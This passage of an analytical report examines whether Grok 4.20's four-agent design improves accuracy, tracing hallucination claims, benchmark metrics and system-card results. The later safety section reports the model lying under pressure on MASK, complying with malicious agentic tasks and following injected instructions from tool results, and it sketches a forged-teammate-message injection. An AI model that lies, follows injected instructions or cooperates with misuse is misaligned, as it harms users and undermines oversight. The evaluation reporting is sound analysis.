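These experiments don't settle the question for Grok 4.20, whose agents can run searches and message one another throughout their work. But they undermine the idea that a team reasons better simply because it has more agents. Results with newer models were much the same. With no token limit, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential team.

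### Broad web searches

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, treat the loss of information as one side of a trade-off. A worker's message removes clutter that might distract the next worker, but it may also remove something the next worker needs. They write the gain from using a team as

gain = H(M | m) − βΔ.

Here M is a worker's full context (not the messages, as in the previous formula) and m is the message it passes on. H(M | m) is how much of the context the message leaves out, Δ is the useful part of what is left out, and β is the weight of that loss. Yu and colleagues expect β to be larger for stronger models, because they cope better with clutter and so gain less from its removal. They didn't measure β, and they judged how hard it would be to write a sufficient message from the structure of each task, so the formula is more an explanation than a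 tested law.

On this account, broad web search should suit a team because the workers hardly need one another's findings. The researchers used 66 tasks from WideSearch, a test in which a model fills in a table from the web. One task asked for the standard products of six spirits brands. GPT-5 divided each task among three workers, who took two brands each in this example, and their results went into one table.

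They measured success with an F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the right entries and adds few wrong ones. They also tested a single agent that followed GPT-5's plan but kept everything in one context.

| F1 score for table entries | One agent | One agent with the team's plan | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 24.4% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.7% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
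| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.0% | 62.8% | 65.6% |

The middle column shows that some of the improvement came from having a good plan. For GPT-4o-mini, the plan alone added 7.8 points and separate workers added another 6.3. The strongest model gained nothing from the plan and 2.8 points from separate workers. That model's team scored slightly below its single agent on whole rows, a stricter measure, at 33.8% against 34.5%.

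Yu and colleagues gave both systems the same maximum number of steps, thirty for the single agent and ten for each of three workers, but didn't equalise tokens. The single agent could therefore use more tokens than the team. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads its whole context every time, one agent reads 465,000 tokens over thirty steps, while three agents read 165,000 in total over ten steps each. The team's saving in money would be smaller, because AI companies often charge less for rereading. Nothing xAI has published suggests that each of Grok's four agents gets only a quarter of the steps a single agent would get, so its team may not save anything this way.

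Teams did worse on other tasks in the same study. In one, the user wanted a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson for no more than $1,400. The workers that chose the flights, hotel and restaurants were not given the budget, and with Qwen3.5-27B the team planned a trip costing $1,599. Across 180 trips, that model met all the hard requirements, such as budget and room type, 43.3% of the time alone and 25.6% as a team. Grok's agents probably all receive the user's whole question, which should prevent this mistake.

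Another failure could more easily happen to Grok. An office task called for a deadline of "next Friday", and the agent that read the records converted this into the wrong date. It passed on only the date, so the agent that created the task could not notice the error. A single agent with the same model could still see the user's words and got the date right.

### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025). It reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's own research test. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent scored 40%, the team would score about 76%.

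One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team divided up the companies and found the correct answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. This task is almost ideal for a team because each company's board can be looked up separately.

The comparison did not give both systems the same number of tokens. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. This correlation doesn't prove that any particular team would lose to a single agent with more tokens, but it makes extra computation a very plausible reason for much of the 90.2% gain.

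Using a better model can also improve results more than using more tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

Still, a single agent can't always use a large budget well. It may stop early, as Qwen3 did, or fill its context window. A team is one practical way to apply more computing to a question, and for someone who needs the list of board members, it hardly matters whether cooperation or the extra computing produced it.

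### Six kinds of task compared

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team design. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the instructions and tools the same. Depending on the team design, the agents followed a leader, debated as equals, worked without any contact, or followed a leader while also messaging each other.

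| Task | One agent | Team directed by a leader | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Finding information across web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Teams helped most on the financial questions because agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately. In Minecraft, each action depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and finished. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on coordination.

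The study's third important result is that adding agents usually didn't help when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of a task's problems. The rule isn't exact, since debate improved results on the office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was already much higher. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, calls the threshold a practical rule and not a universal principle. The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the cases used to check it, but there were only sixteen.

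The design with a leader and messages between workers is the closest of the five to Grok 4.20's. It succeeded 45.2% of the time across all six tasks, slightly less than the single agent's 46.6%, and needed about six times as many turns of reasoning and response. On financial analysis, which suited a team, it reached 60.4%, a large gain despite the messages between workers.

The budgets in this comparison may not have been fully equal. Kim, Gu and colleagues write that every system had the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that the single agent had five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the design most like Grok's, although the two succeeded almost equally often. Both statements can be true only if that total left out much of the text that the agents exchanged. In that case, the teams had extra computation, and their results look somewhat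 better than they would have on an equal budget.

The number of turns grows faster than the size of the team. The researchers' formula, 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, gives about 36 turns for four agents and about 340 for sixteen. They tested no more than nine agents, so the second figure is a long extrapolation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reported a less severe pattern in building web applications, where tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Total token use still rose with every increase in team size.

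### Which of these tasks are like questions to Grok?

Matching these tasks to what people ask a chatbot takes some guesswork. Many everyday questions ask for an explanation, a short piece of writing or a single fact. A current model already answers most of these well, with a success rate far above the 45% threshold, so a team has little room to do better.

Questions that require connecting several facts are closer to the ones Tran and Kiela used, except that Grok can look the facts up. One agent would normally be a sensible choice for these, because each search depends on the result of the last. It is less clear whether a team would be better for checking a claim on X. A single good source may be enough, but if the claim is disputed, agents that research each side separately could find more evidence than a single agent would.

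Fixing a program is often a step-by-step task, like those that teams handled badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. Grok's agents might still help by suggesting causes of a fault, as long as one agent then makes the repair.

A team is best suited to requests like xAI's suggested comparison of three electric car makers by battery, range, charging and sales. Each part needs its own sources, the leader can easily combine the findings, and a single agent might stop before finding all the information. Even here, the WideSearch results suggest a modest improvement for a strong model, and Grok 4.20 is considerably stronger than the models that gained most.

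The fixed team therefore probably helps least with the questions people ask most often, while using roughly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Subscribers don't pay for each token, so they may reasonably accept any improvement that doesn't make them wait too long. A developer who pays for each request has more reason to try one agent first and save the team for broad research.

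## Did the four-agent design cut hallucinations by 65%?

There is no good evidence that it did. The popular claim is that four agents checking one another's work cut Grok's hallucination rate from about 12% to 4.2%. But these figures appeared in November 2025, three months before the four-agent beta, and they compare two earlier models that each answered alone. A 78% "non-hallucination rate", also often quoted in favour of the four-agent design, comes from a test of Grok 4.20 in single-agent mode.

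### Where the figures come from

xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that its hallucination rate was 4.22%, compared with 12.09% for an earlier model, Grok 4 Fast. The fall is 7.87 percentage points, or 65% of the original rate.

The announcement, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), says that both models had web search and answered without a reasoning step. xAI notes that such fast models are prone to factual errors because they reason little and can make only a limited number of tool calls. It links the improvement to the last stage of Grok 4.1's training, which aimed to reduce false statements in answers to requests for information. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a version that answers directly and a version that reasons first, but does not mention a team of agents.

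### How xAI measured the rate

xAI took a sample of questions that real users had asked Grok when they wanted information. The sample was stratified, which means that xAI sorted the questions into groups and drew some from each. It then looked at the individual claims in each answer. For example, "The bridge opened in 1937 and is 1.7 miles long" contains two claims, and either could be wrong.

xAI calculated the percentage of claims in each answer that had a major or minor error, then averaged these percentages to get the hallucination rate. An error in an answer with few claims therefore raises the rate more than an error in an answer with many. For example, if one answer has one error in ten claims (10%) and another has one error in two claims (50%), the hallucination rate is 30%, although only two of the twelve claims (17%) are wrong.

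More than 4.22% of answers could have contained an error, because 4.22% is the rate per claim and one answer can make many claims. If every answer made 20 claims and each had an independent 4.22% chance of being wrong, 58% of answers would contain at least one error. At a 12.09% chance, 92% would. The real shares were probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in answers to difficult questions, but users could still have seen false statements fairly often.

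A model can also lower its hallucination rate by making fewer risky claims. The announcement includes two answers to a question about what to see in San Francisco. The older Grok gives prices for Alcatraz tickets, parking, museums and buses, any of which could be out of date, while Grok 4.1 gives no prices. xAI chose this example to show the new model's style, and it doesn't prove that vaguer answers caused the fall in the rate. To check that, readers would need to know how many claims each model made, which xAI doesn't report in the announcement. It also doesn't report how many questions it used or who, or what, judged the claims.

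According to the model card, Grok 4.1 without reasoning did worse than Grok 4 on two other measures of reliability. It contradicted its own beliefs under pressure in 46% of cases on the MASK test, compared with 43% for Grok 4, and it went along with a user's wrong suggestion 23% of the time, compared with 7%. The hallucination figures use Grok 4 Fast as the baseline, so these results don't contradict them, but a user might well describe both problems as hallucination.

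### The biography test

xAI also tested both models on FActScore, a public test that asks for biographies of 500 people. The method splits each biography into separate facts and checks them against a reference source, normally Wikipedia. The usual score is the percentage of facts that the source supports, so higher is better. xAI labelled its chart "lower score is better", so it presumably reported the percentage that the source did not support.

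VentureBeat gives the scores as 9.89% for the earlier model and 2.97% for Grok 4.1, a fall of 70%. This is useful support for the first result because xAI didn't choose the questions. But the test is easier for a model with web search, which can often open the person's Wikipedia page and summarise it. A low error rate on biographies is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy on questions whose answers are scattered across several sources.

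In tests by Du and colleagues, discussion between agents reduced inaccurate facts in biographies by 23%, well short of 65%. Their models were also much older than Grok 4.20 and had no web search.

### How the claim moved to Grok 4.20

By 20 February 2026, three days after the beta began, the 65% figure had become a claim about the four agents' effect on hallucinations. Intelligibberish's *xAI's Grok 4.20 Uses Four AI Agents That Argue With Each Other* attributes the claim to xAI but doesn't cite a company statement. Later articles repeated the percentages but used them for different comparisons.

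| Source | Original figure or comparison | Improved figure |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Grok 4 Fast, 12.09% | Grok 4.1, 4.22% |
| Intelligibberish | Grok 4.1, no rate given | Grok 4.20's four agents, 65% lower |
| Hanks, in *Grok 4.20* | "Single-model baselines", about 12% | Grok 4.20's four agents, 4.2% |
| AI Tool Briefing | "Industry baseline", about 12% | Grok 4.20, about 4.2% |

The figures in the later versions of the claim are inconsistent. Grok 4.1 already had a hallucination rate of 4.22%, so a further cut of 65% would have brought Grok 4.20 down to about 1.5%, not 4.2%. The 12.09% is also mislabeled as an "industry baseline", because it was one xAI model's score on questions from xAI's own users.

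Most likely, someone took the figures from the November launch and assumed that they described the new design. xAI could have run a new test on Grok 4.20 and got the same two numbers, but that would be a remarkable coincidence, and the company would have had to compare the four agents with a model as error-prone as Grok 4 Fast instead of with Grok 4.1.

### Has xAI made a separate claim about the team?

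Neither xAI's developer guide nor its system card reports a measured reduction like this. Musk or an xAI employee may have made the claim in a post or interview, but neither Intelligibberish nor Hanks cites one.

xAI did announce a related improvement in March. According to Aigazine, the release notes for the second beta promised less "hallucination of capabilities", which means that Grok would less often claim to have features it lacks. This was one of several fixes made two weeks after the team's release, and a model can improve in this way without any teammates.

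Google Cloud and Cloudflare both resell access to Grok 4.20. Google Cloud's product page, *Grok 4.20*, advertises "extremely low hallucination rates", but it offers only the single-agent versions. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* describes the multi-agent version and promises parallel research, but doesn't mention hallucinations.

The simplest way to check the claim would be to put the November questions to Grok 4.20 in both modes and judge the answers the same way. Only xAI can do this, since it has not published the questions.

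### What does the 78% measure?

In March 2026, The Decoder reported that Grok 4.20 had set a record on AA-Omniscience with a 78% non-hallucination rate. This doesn't mean that 78% of its answers were right.

The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain. It measures what a model can recall and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly:

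hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

When Grok 4.20 didn't give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 22% of the time, which is its hallucination rate. The other 78% of the time, its non-hallucination rate, it declined, admitted ignorance or gave only part of the answer. Kuzevska, who runs a marketing company, quotes a post in which Artificial Analysis put the previous record at a 25% hallucination rate, by Claude Haiku 4.5.

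Three invented models show how much declining can improve this rate. Each faces 100 questions and gives no partial answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25 | 15 | 60 | 60 / 75 = 80% |
| Knowledgeable | 60 | 15 | 25 | 25 / 40 = 62.5% |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 / 100 = 100% |

The cautious model and the knowledgeable model make the same number of false statements, but the cautious one has the better rate because it declines more often. The silent model has a perfect rate but is useless because it answers nothing. Something similar happened in September, when MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It presumably declined nearly every question.

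Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a combined score, in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining earns nothing. The cautious model scores 10, the knowledgeable model 45 and the silent model 0. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, explains that without a penalty for wrong answers, developers have an incentive to train models to guess.

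### How accurate was Grok 4.20?

The April update of Grok 4.20 answered only about 27% of the questions correctly, based on two later results. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) gives Grok 4.3's accuracy as 35%, and Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) puts Grok 4.3 eight points above the updated Grok 4.20. The March version's accuracy was probably similar.

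If it was, then out of every 100 questions the March version got about 27 right and 16 wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 57. More than a third of its 43 full answers were wrong. The questions are deliberately difficult, and a user asking everyday questions would see far fewer errors. Still, someone could easily take "78% non-hallucination" to mean that a confident answer from Grok was very likely to be true.

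Caution is still valuable, because someone checking the dose of a medicine is much better off with "I don't know" than with an invented number. For that user, the March record was a real achievement, though it came from declining to answer rather than from knowing more.

### Which version did Artificial Analysis test?

The single-agent version with reasoning holds the record. By late April, the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave "Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)" a hallucination rate of 22%, which matches the March result. The company's model page, *Grok 4.20 0309 v2*, lists a reasoning version and a non-reasoning version but no multi-agent one. A blog post, gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Beta*, says that Artificial Analysis had not tested the four-agent team.

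One agent working alone set the 78% record, so it is not evidence for or against the four-agent design. Build Fast with AI nonetheless calls it the "clearest quantitative signal" that the agents' review of one another's work is effective, and Hanks also counts it in the team's favour.

The team might score better than a single agent if disagreement prompts the leader to decline, or worse if one confident agent leads it to answer when a single agent would have said it didn't know. Because the test measures recall, even a good result would be weak evidence of how well the team divides up a search.

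### Where does the 83% come from?

Hanks writes that xAI claims a non-hallucination rate of 83% "in internal testing", but cites no source. The number almost certainly comes from Artificial Analysis. Its April leaderboard lists the updated version, "Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)", with a hallucination rate of 17%, or a non-hallucination rate of 83%. The update came out on 7 April, and Hanks's guide gives prices as of that month.

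The two figures therefore come from the same outside test of successive versions of the model, rather than one from an independent test and a more generous one from xAI. Both are for a single agent, so the five-point improvement shows that a model update can change the hallucination rate without a change in the number of agents.

### Later scores on the same test

xAI's next models knew much more than Grok 4.20 but declined less readily. The scores for Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 come from Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, who takes them from Artificial Analysis. The last column follows from the other two: for Grok 4.7, it is 29% of the 53 questions in 100 that the model did not answer correctly.

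| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20, April update | About 27% | 17% | About 12 |
| Grok 4.3 | 35% | 25% | 16 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52% | 54% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 48% | 34% | 18 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 29% | 15 |

Grok 4.7 has a considerably higher hallucination rate than Grok 4.20, but per 100 questions it gives only about three more wrong answers and about 20 more right ones, which most users would probably prefer. Grok 4.5 gave more than twice as many wrong answers as Grok 4.20 but still had a higher combined score. Artificial Analysis says that larger models often have more knowledge but are also more confident in it.

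Grok 4.7 gives a wrong answer to about 15% of the questions in the whole test. Cross misreads the rate by writing that it generates false information "nearly one time in three", which would be true only of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

Other models have since beaten the March record. In September, two small models had rates of 12% and 13%, in addition to MiniCPM5-1B's 1%. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, so the current scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. At the start of November, the leaderboard for the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, had Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

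### A small test of Grok 4.20 Heavy

Kuzevska ran her own test in March, comparing Grok 4.20 Heavy, which probably has sixteen agents, with three rival chatbots. Four of her 22 questions were meant to make a model invent something. Grok passed three. For example, it declined to give a revenue figure for her private company, which has never published one. ChatGPT and Claude also passed three.

All four chatbots failed the last trap, a question about how many Chinese military aircraft had flown near Taiwan on 7 March. They answered two, but according to a CNN report that Kuzevska used as her reference, the two aircraft appeared on 6 March and there was no reported activity the next day. Grok had given the right date earlier in the same conversation.

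Kuzevska's argument that AA-Omniscience doesn't measure this kind of mistake is only partly right, because a wrong date would count as a wrong answer there too. The more important difference is that her question was about the previous week's news, so Grok had to look it up. Taiwan's defence ministry publishes its counts each morning for the preceding 24 hours, and the chatbots may have mistaken the date of a report for the date of the flights. If so, adding agents might not have helped, since they could all have misread the same report.

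Four questions are far too few to estimate a hallucination rate. Kuzevska also didn't ask Grok 4.20 the same questions in single-agent mode, so her results can't show whether the extra agents prevented any errors.

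## What do tests of both modes of Grok 4.20 show?

xAI reports six results for both modes in its April system card. The four-agent team does not do clearly better on any of them, and it does clearly worse on one, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, the team placed slightly below the single-agent reasoning version.

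| Test | What the figure measures | Single agent | Team | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Calibration error | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Misleading hint | Share of answers that changed | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| User's stated belief | Share of paired answers that differed substantially | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Harmful requests | Share answered | 0.00 | 0.00 | Not given |
| Harmful requests with a user jailbreak | Share answered | 0.01 | 0.02 | Not given |
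| Harmful requests with a system jailbreak | Share answered | 0.00 | 0.00 | Not given |

Lower is better in every row. The card gives no margins of error and rounds every figure to two decimal places, so some of the differences could be due to chance or rounding.

### Does the team know when it is wrong?

The first row shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-level test on which Grok 4 Heavy scored higher than ordinary Grok 4. xAI asked each mode for an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, and another language model judged whether the answer was right. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence score is 70%.

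To calculate the calibration error, xAI sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. It then took the root mean square of the gaps, which means it squared each gap, weighted the square by the band's share of the answers, added the results and took the square root. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, which fall into only three of the bands.

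| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 35 (70%) | 25 points |
| 60–70% | 30 | 65% | 15 (50%) | 15 points |
| 20–30% | 20 | 25% | 5 (25%) | 0 points |

√(0.5 × 0.25² + 0.3 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0²) = √0.038 ≈ 0.19

This happens to equal the single agent's error. If only 30 of the 50 most confident answers had been right, the gap in the top band would have been 35 points and the total error √0.068, or about 0.26, which is the team's figure. In this example, five more wrong answers among those 50 account for the difference between the two modes.

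The seven-point difference between the two modes is probably real. If xAI used all 2,500 questions, chance in the selection of questions would typically shift each figure by about one point at most. The difference is still much smaller than the improvement over Grok 4. A model would get Grok 4's error of 0.58 if, for example, it always claimed 84% confidence and was right 26% of the time.

The team could have answered more questions correctly despite its poorer calibration. Suppose one agent is right 40% of the time with an average stated confidence of 59%, while a team is right 45% of the time with an average of 71%. The team is more accurate, but its confidence is too high by 26 points instead of 19. The card omits both modes' accuracy on the exam, so readers can't tell whether the team was more accurate. Because the gaps are squared, an underconfident model could also have the same error.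 However, xAI lists the result under "overconfidence", which is the usual problem on very hard questions.

Agreement between the agents could explain why the team was worse calibrated. In the earlier example, four agents are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would be right 99.6% of the time when all four agreed. But if shared training led all four to the same answer in half of cases, they would be right only 85.7% of the time when they agreed. A leader that treated its teammates as independent would then be about 14 points too confident in unanimous answers.

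Training is another possible cause. xAI says it penalised undesirable behavior during training, and it may have worked more on a single agent's confidence than on a leader's confidence when answering for a team. xAI could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the extra error comes mainly from questions on which the agents agreed.

Whatever the cause, this is the card's closest test of whether teammates help Grok notice that it might be wrong, and the result suggests that they don't. The use of four agents is therefore not a good reason to trust a confident answer more.

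### Hints, beliefs and harmful requests

The next two rows measure sycophancy. In the first test, from Anthropic, the user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. In xAI's example, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and guesses nitrogen. The right answer is hydrogen. The single agent changed its answer in 4% of cases and the team in 3%.

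xAI built the second test from real conversations. It took a question such as what Grok thinks of UFO sightings and made two versions, one from a user who believes in aliens and one from a user who doesn't. The single agent's two answers differed substantially in 35% of pairs and the team's in 38%.

The team therefore did slightly better on one test of sycophancy and slightly worse on the other. The card doesn't give the number of questions in either test. xAI would have needed roughly 2,000 pairs in each mode to distinguish the three-point difference in the second test from chance. The one-point difference in the first would have required about 2,700 questions, and rounding could account for nearly all of it. xAI calls the two modes "roughly similar" to Grok 4 on the second test.

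There is also little reason to expect the other agents to help much here, because a misleading hint probably reaches all four. They would be more likely to catch a mistake that only one agent had made.

The harmful requests come from an internal collection of several thousand prompts in six languages, all of which break xAI's safety rules. Both modes refused almost all of them. The 0.00 in the table covers any answer rate below 0.5%, so if there were 3,000 prompts, each mode could have answered up to 14.

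A jailbreak is wording meant to trick a model into answering a request it would otherwise refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. A user jailbreak goes in the user's message, and a system jailbreak presumably goes in the system prompt. With user jailbreaks, the single agent answered 1% of requests and the team answered 2%. The true rates could be 1.4% and 1.6%, so the team may not be twice as easy to trick. The result is weak evidence that the team is slightly less safe and stronger evidence that the two modes are similarly safe.

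### How did voters rank the two versions?

Arena shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. Voters should prefer a model that scores 10 points higher than another about 51% of the time, and one that scores 100 points higher about 64% of the time.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records three entries for Grok 4.20. The first, Beta1, joined the text ranking on 25 February, before developers had access to the model. The reasoning version followed on 16 March and the multi-agent version on 31 March. These two both have "0309" in their names, so they make the best comparison. Beta1 was probably a single agent too, because xAI later submitted the multi-agent version separately, but Arena does not specify this.

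| Entry | Text, 8 April | Vision, March | Search, late March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta1 | 4th | Not listed | 7th |
| Reasoning | 7th | 11th | Not listed |
| Multi-agent | 9th | 22nd | 7th |

The text ranks come from MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), a bank's copy of the leaderboard. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) gives the vision ranks, for questions about images, and the team's search rank. That roundup labels two sets of ranks "Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning". The second set almost certainly belongs to the team, because it covers exactly the three rankings that the team had just joined. Aigazine also gives those ranks for the multi-agent version.

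The four-agent version ranked below the reasoning version in both text and vision, but the gap in text was probably tiny. In April, the four-agent version ranked between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in text. A March copy of the scores in CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* lists those two models at 1482 and 1475, and the Grok reasoning version at 1481, give or take nine points. If the scores had changed little by April, the two Grok versions were within about ten points of each other, and voters choosing between them would have split almost evenly.

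Web search should suit the team better. On 26 March, an xAI model was seventh in Arena's search ranking with 1207 points. This must have been Beta1, because xAI's other entries had been well behind a month earlier. The team entered the ranking five days later, also in seventh place. Second and eighth place had been only 12 points apart, so the team probably scored close to Beta1. Anthropic's leading entry had 1254 points, which means it would beat a model with 1207 points in about 57% of votes.

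These are early scores, which can change as more votes come in. Beta1 started at 1225 points in Arena's search ranking of 25 February, with 4,687 votes, and lost 18 points over the next month as it collected about 12,000 more. The team's first score could have been off by a similar amount in either direction. Arena publishes its past leaderboards as a dataset, so it should be possible to follow the team's score over a longer period.

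Aigazine sees signs in the results that the team does better on harder questions. The team ranked third for medicine and healthcare and sixth for expert prompts, mathematics and law, but eleventh for text overall. This reading is plausible, but Aigazine doesn't compare the team in those categories with the single-agent version, which might have the same strengths.

The samples are also small. Arena says expert prompts make up only 5.5% of the total. The reasoning version's margin of error was nine points, based on about 4,500 votes. If the four-agent version had a similar number of votes, its margin of error on expert prompts alone would be about 38 points. Only 55 points separated the top 30 models in the overall text ranking, so its sixth place could easily have been second or twentieth.

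Arena may also miss some of a team's strengths. Most voters won't check every figure in a long answer, so an answer with fewer mistakes doesn't necessarily win. Many of their questions are probably easy enough for one agent, and Arena may have run its text ranking without the search tools. The results are therefore evidence that users didn't much prefer the team's answers, but weaker evidence that those answers were no more accurate.

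### Did the team win the trading contest?

Supporters of the four-agent design often cite Grok 4.20's win in the Alpha Arena trading contest. According to Aigazine, the model finished Season 1.5 with $16,171, ahead of DeepSeek Chat V3.1 with $12,890 and GPT-5.1 with $11,868.

There is no good evidence that a team of agents did the trading. Grok 4.20 had several entries, which Aigazine distinguishes by their trading instructions, such as a baseline version and one that focused on leverage (trading with borrowed money). BestHub credits the win to a strategy called "Situational Awareness". Neither source describes one entry as a single agent and another as four. The contest also seems to have taken place before the February beta, since two competing models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, were new in November 2025.

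Even if four agents had been running, the result would be little evidence of whether four trade better than one. Grok's entries finished first, fourth, fifth and seventh, so the same model could win or finish in the middle depending on its instructions and luck. To measure the effect of using four agents, the organisers would have had to give one agent and four agents the same trading instructions and repeat the contest many times.

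People who test Grok through the consumer app have a similar problem because they may not know which mode answered. BestHub's reviewer asked Grok 4.20 a simple question and got an answer in under a minute from what the review calls the default agent. A harder request, for an animated drawing of a sundial, "triggered the multi-agent mode". This is one reviewer's impression, but it suggests the app may sometimes have used a single agent. A tester who assumed four agents answered every question could credit the team with a single agent's work. The developer versions avoid this problem because the tester chooses the mode by name.

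### Which tests left out the team?

xAI tested the single agent on much more than the team, and several of the missing results concern risks that a team could change.

MASK measures how often a model lies under pressure. Grok 4.20's single agent contradicted its own beliefs in 27% of cases, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI left the four-agent team out of this test because MASK changes the system prompt, which interferes with the sub-agents' instructions.

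This explanation is reasonable, because a team without its instructions would no longer be the product that people use. But xAI could have put the same pressure in the user's message and left the system prompt unchanged. The scores would then have allowed a comparison between the two modes, though not with published MASK results.

AgentHarm tests whether a model will use tools to carry out explicitly malicious tasks, such as fraud. The single agent complied with 30% of these requests, far more than the share of harmful requests it answered in ordinary chat. AgentDojo hides hostile instructions in the material that a model's tools return, such as an email telling the model to forward the user's messages to a stranger. These attacks succeeded against the single agent 33% of the time.

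xAI gives no reason for leaving the team out of these two tests. The cause may be practical. Both tests come with their own simulated tools, such as an email account, and xAI's guide does not let developers give the team such functions. Still, xAI controls the software and could presumably have added them for a test.

An AgentDojo result for the team would be the most useful one to have, because four agents can read more web pages than one and so may encounter more hostile text. If all four read a hostile page and each had an independent 33% chance of following its instructions, at least one would follow them 1 − 0.67⁴ = 80% of the time. An attack that works on one copy of a model would probably work on the others, so the real figure should be lower. The leader might also ignore a teammate that behaved strangely.

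On the other hand, the way the agents communicate could help an attacker. Because a teammate's message can appear at the end of a tool's results, a hostile web page could include a fake one. An agent might trust "Benjamin has confirmed this figure" more than a stranger's website. Only a test of the team would show whether this attack works.

xAI's alignment audit also covers only the single agent. In the audit, an automated system builds detailed scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of chat scenarios, compared with 19% for Grok 4. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate was 32%, twice Grok 4's 16%. xAI attributes this to the new model's greater willingness to follow system prompts. A team might do better if one agent objected to a harmful plan, or worse if the agents split the plan into parts that each looked harmless.

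Finally, xAI measured dangerous abilities only in the single agent. These tests cover biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation, and they measure how much harm a model could help someone do, so the strongest version of the product is the important one to test. On CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, the single agent succeeded 53% of the time without help. A team might well do better, because a hacking attempt either works or doesn't, so an agent that succeeds can easily prove its answer to the others.

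xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 does not greatly increase the risk of cyberattacks, partly because its CyBench score is no higher than those of the best existing models. That may be true of the team as well, but the single-agent score can't establish it.

### What can outside evaluators find out?

The card mentions that outside evaluators tested an early version of Grok 4.20 for refusals and deceptive behavior. xAI does not publish their findings or specify which mode the evaluators tested. Other researchers can test the team through the developer version, but they receive the sub-agents' work only in encrypted form.

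They can therefore measure how often the team is wrong, but they often can't find out why. In the invented tram example, the team gave the wrong cost because the leader relied on an outdated page instead of Benjamin's newspaper article. From outside, this looks the same as if nobody had found the article, or if Benjamin had found it and not mentioned it. The first failure calls for a better leader, the second for better searching and the third for better messages.

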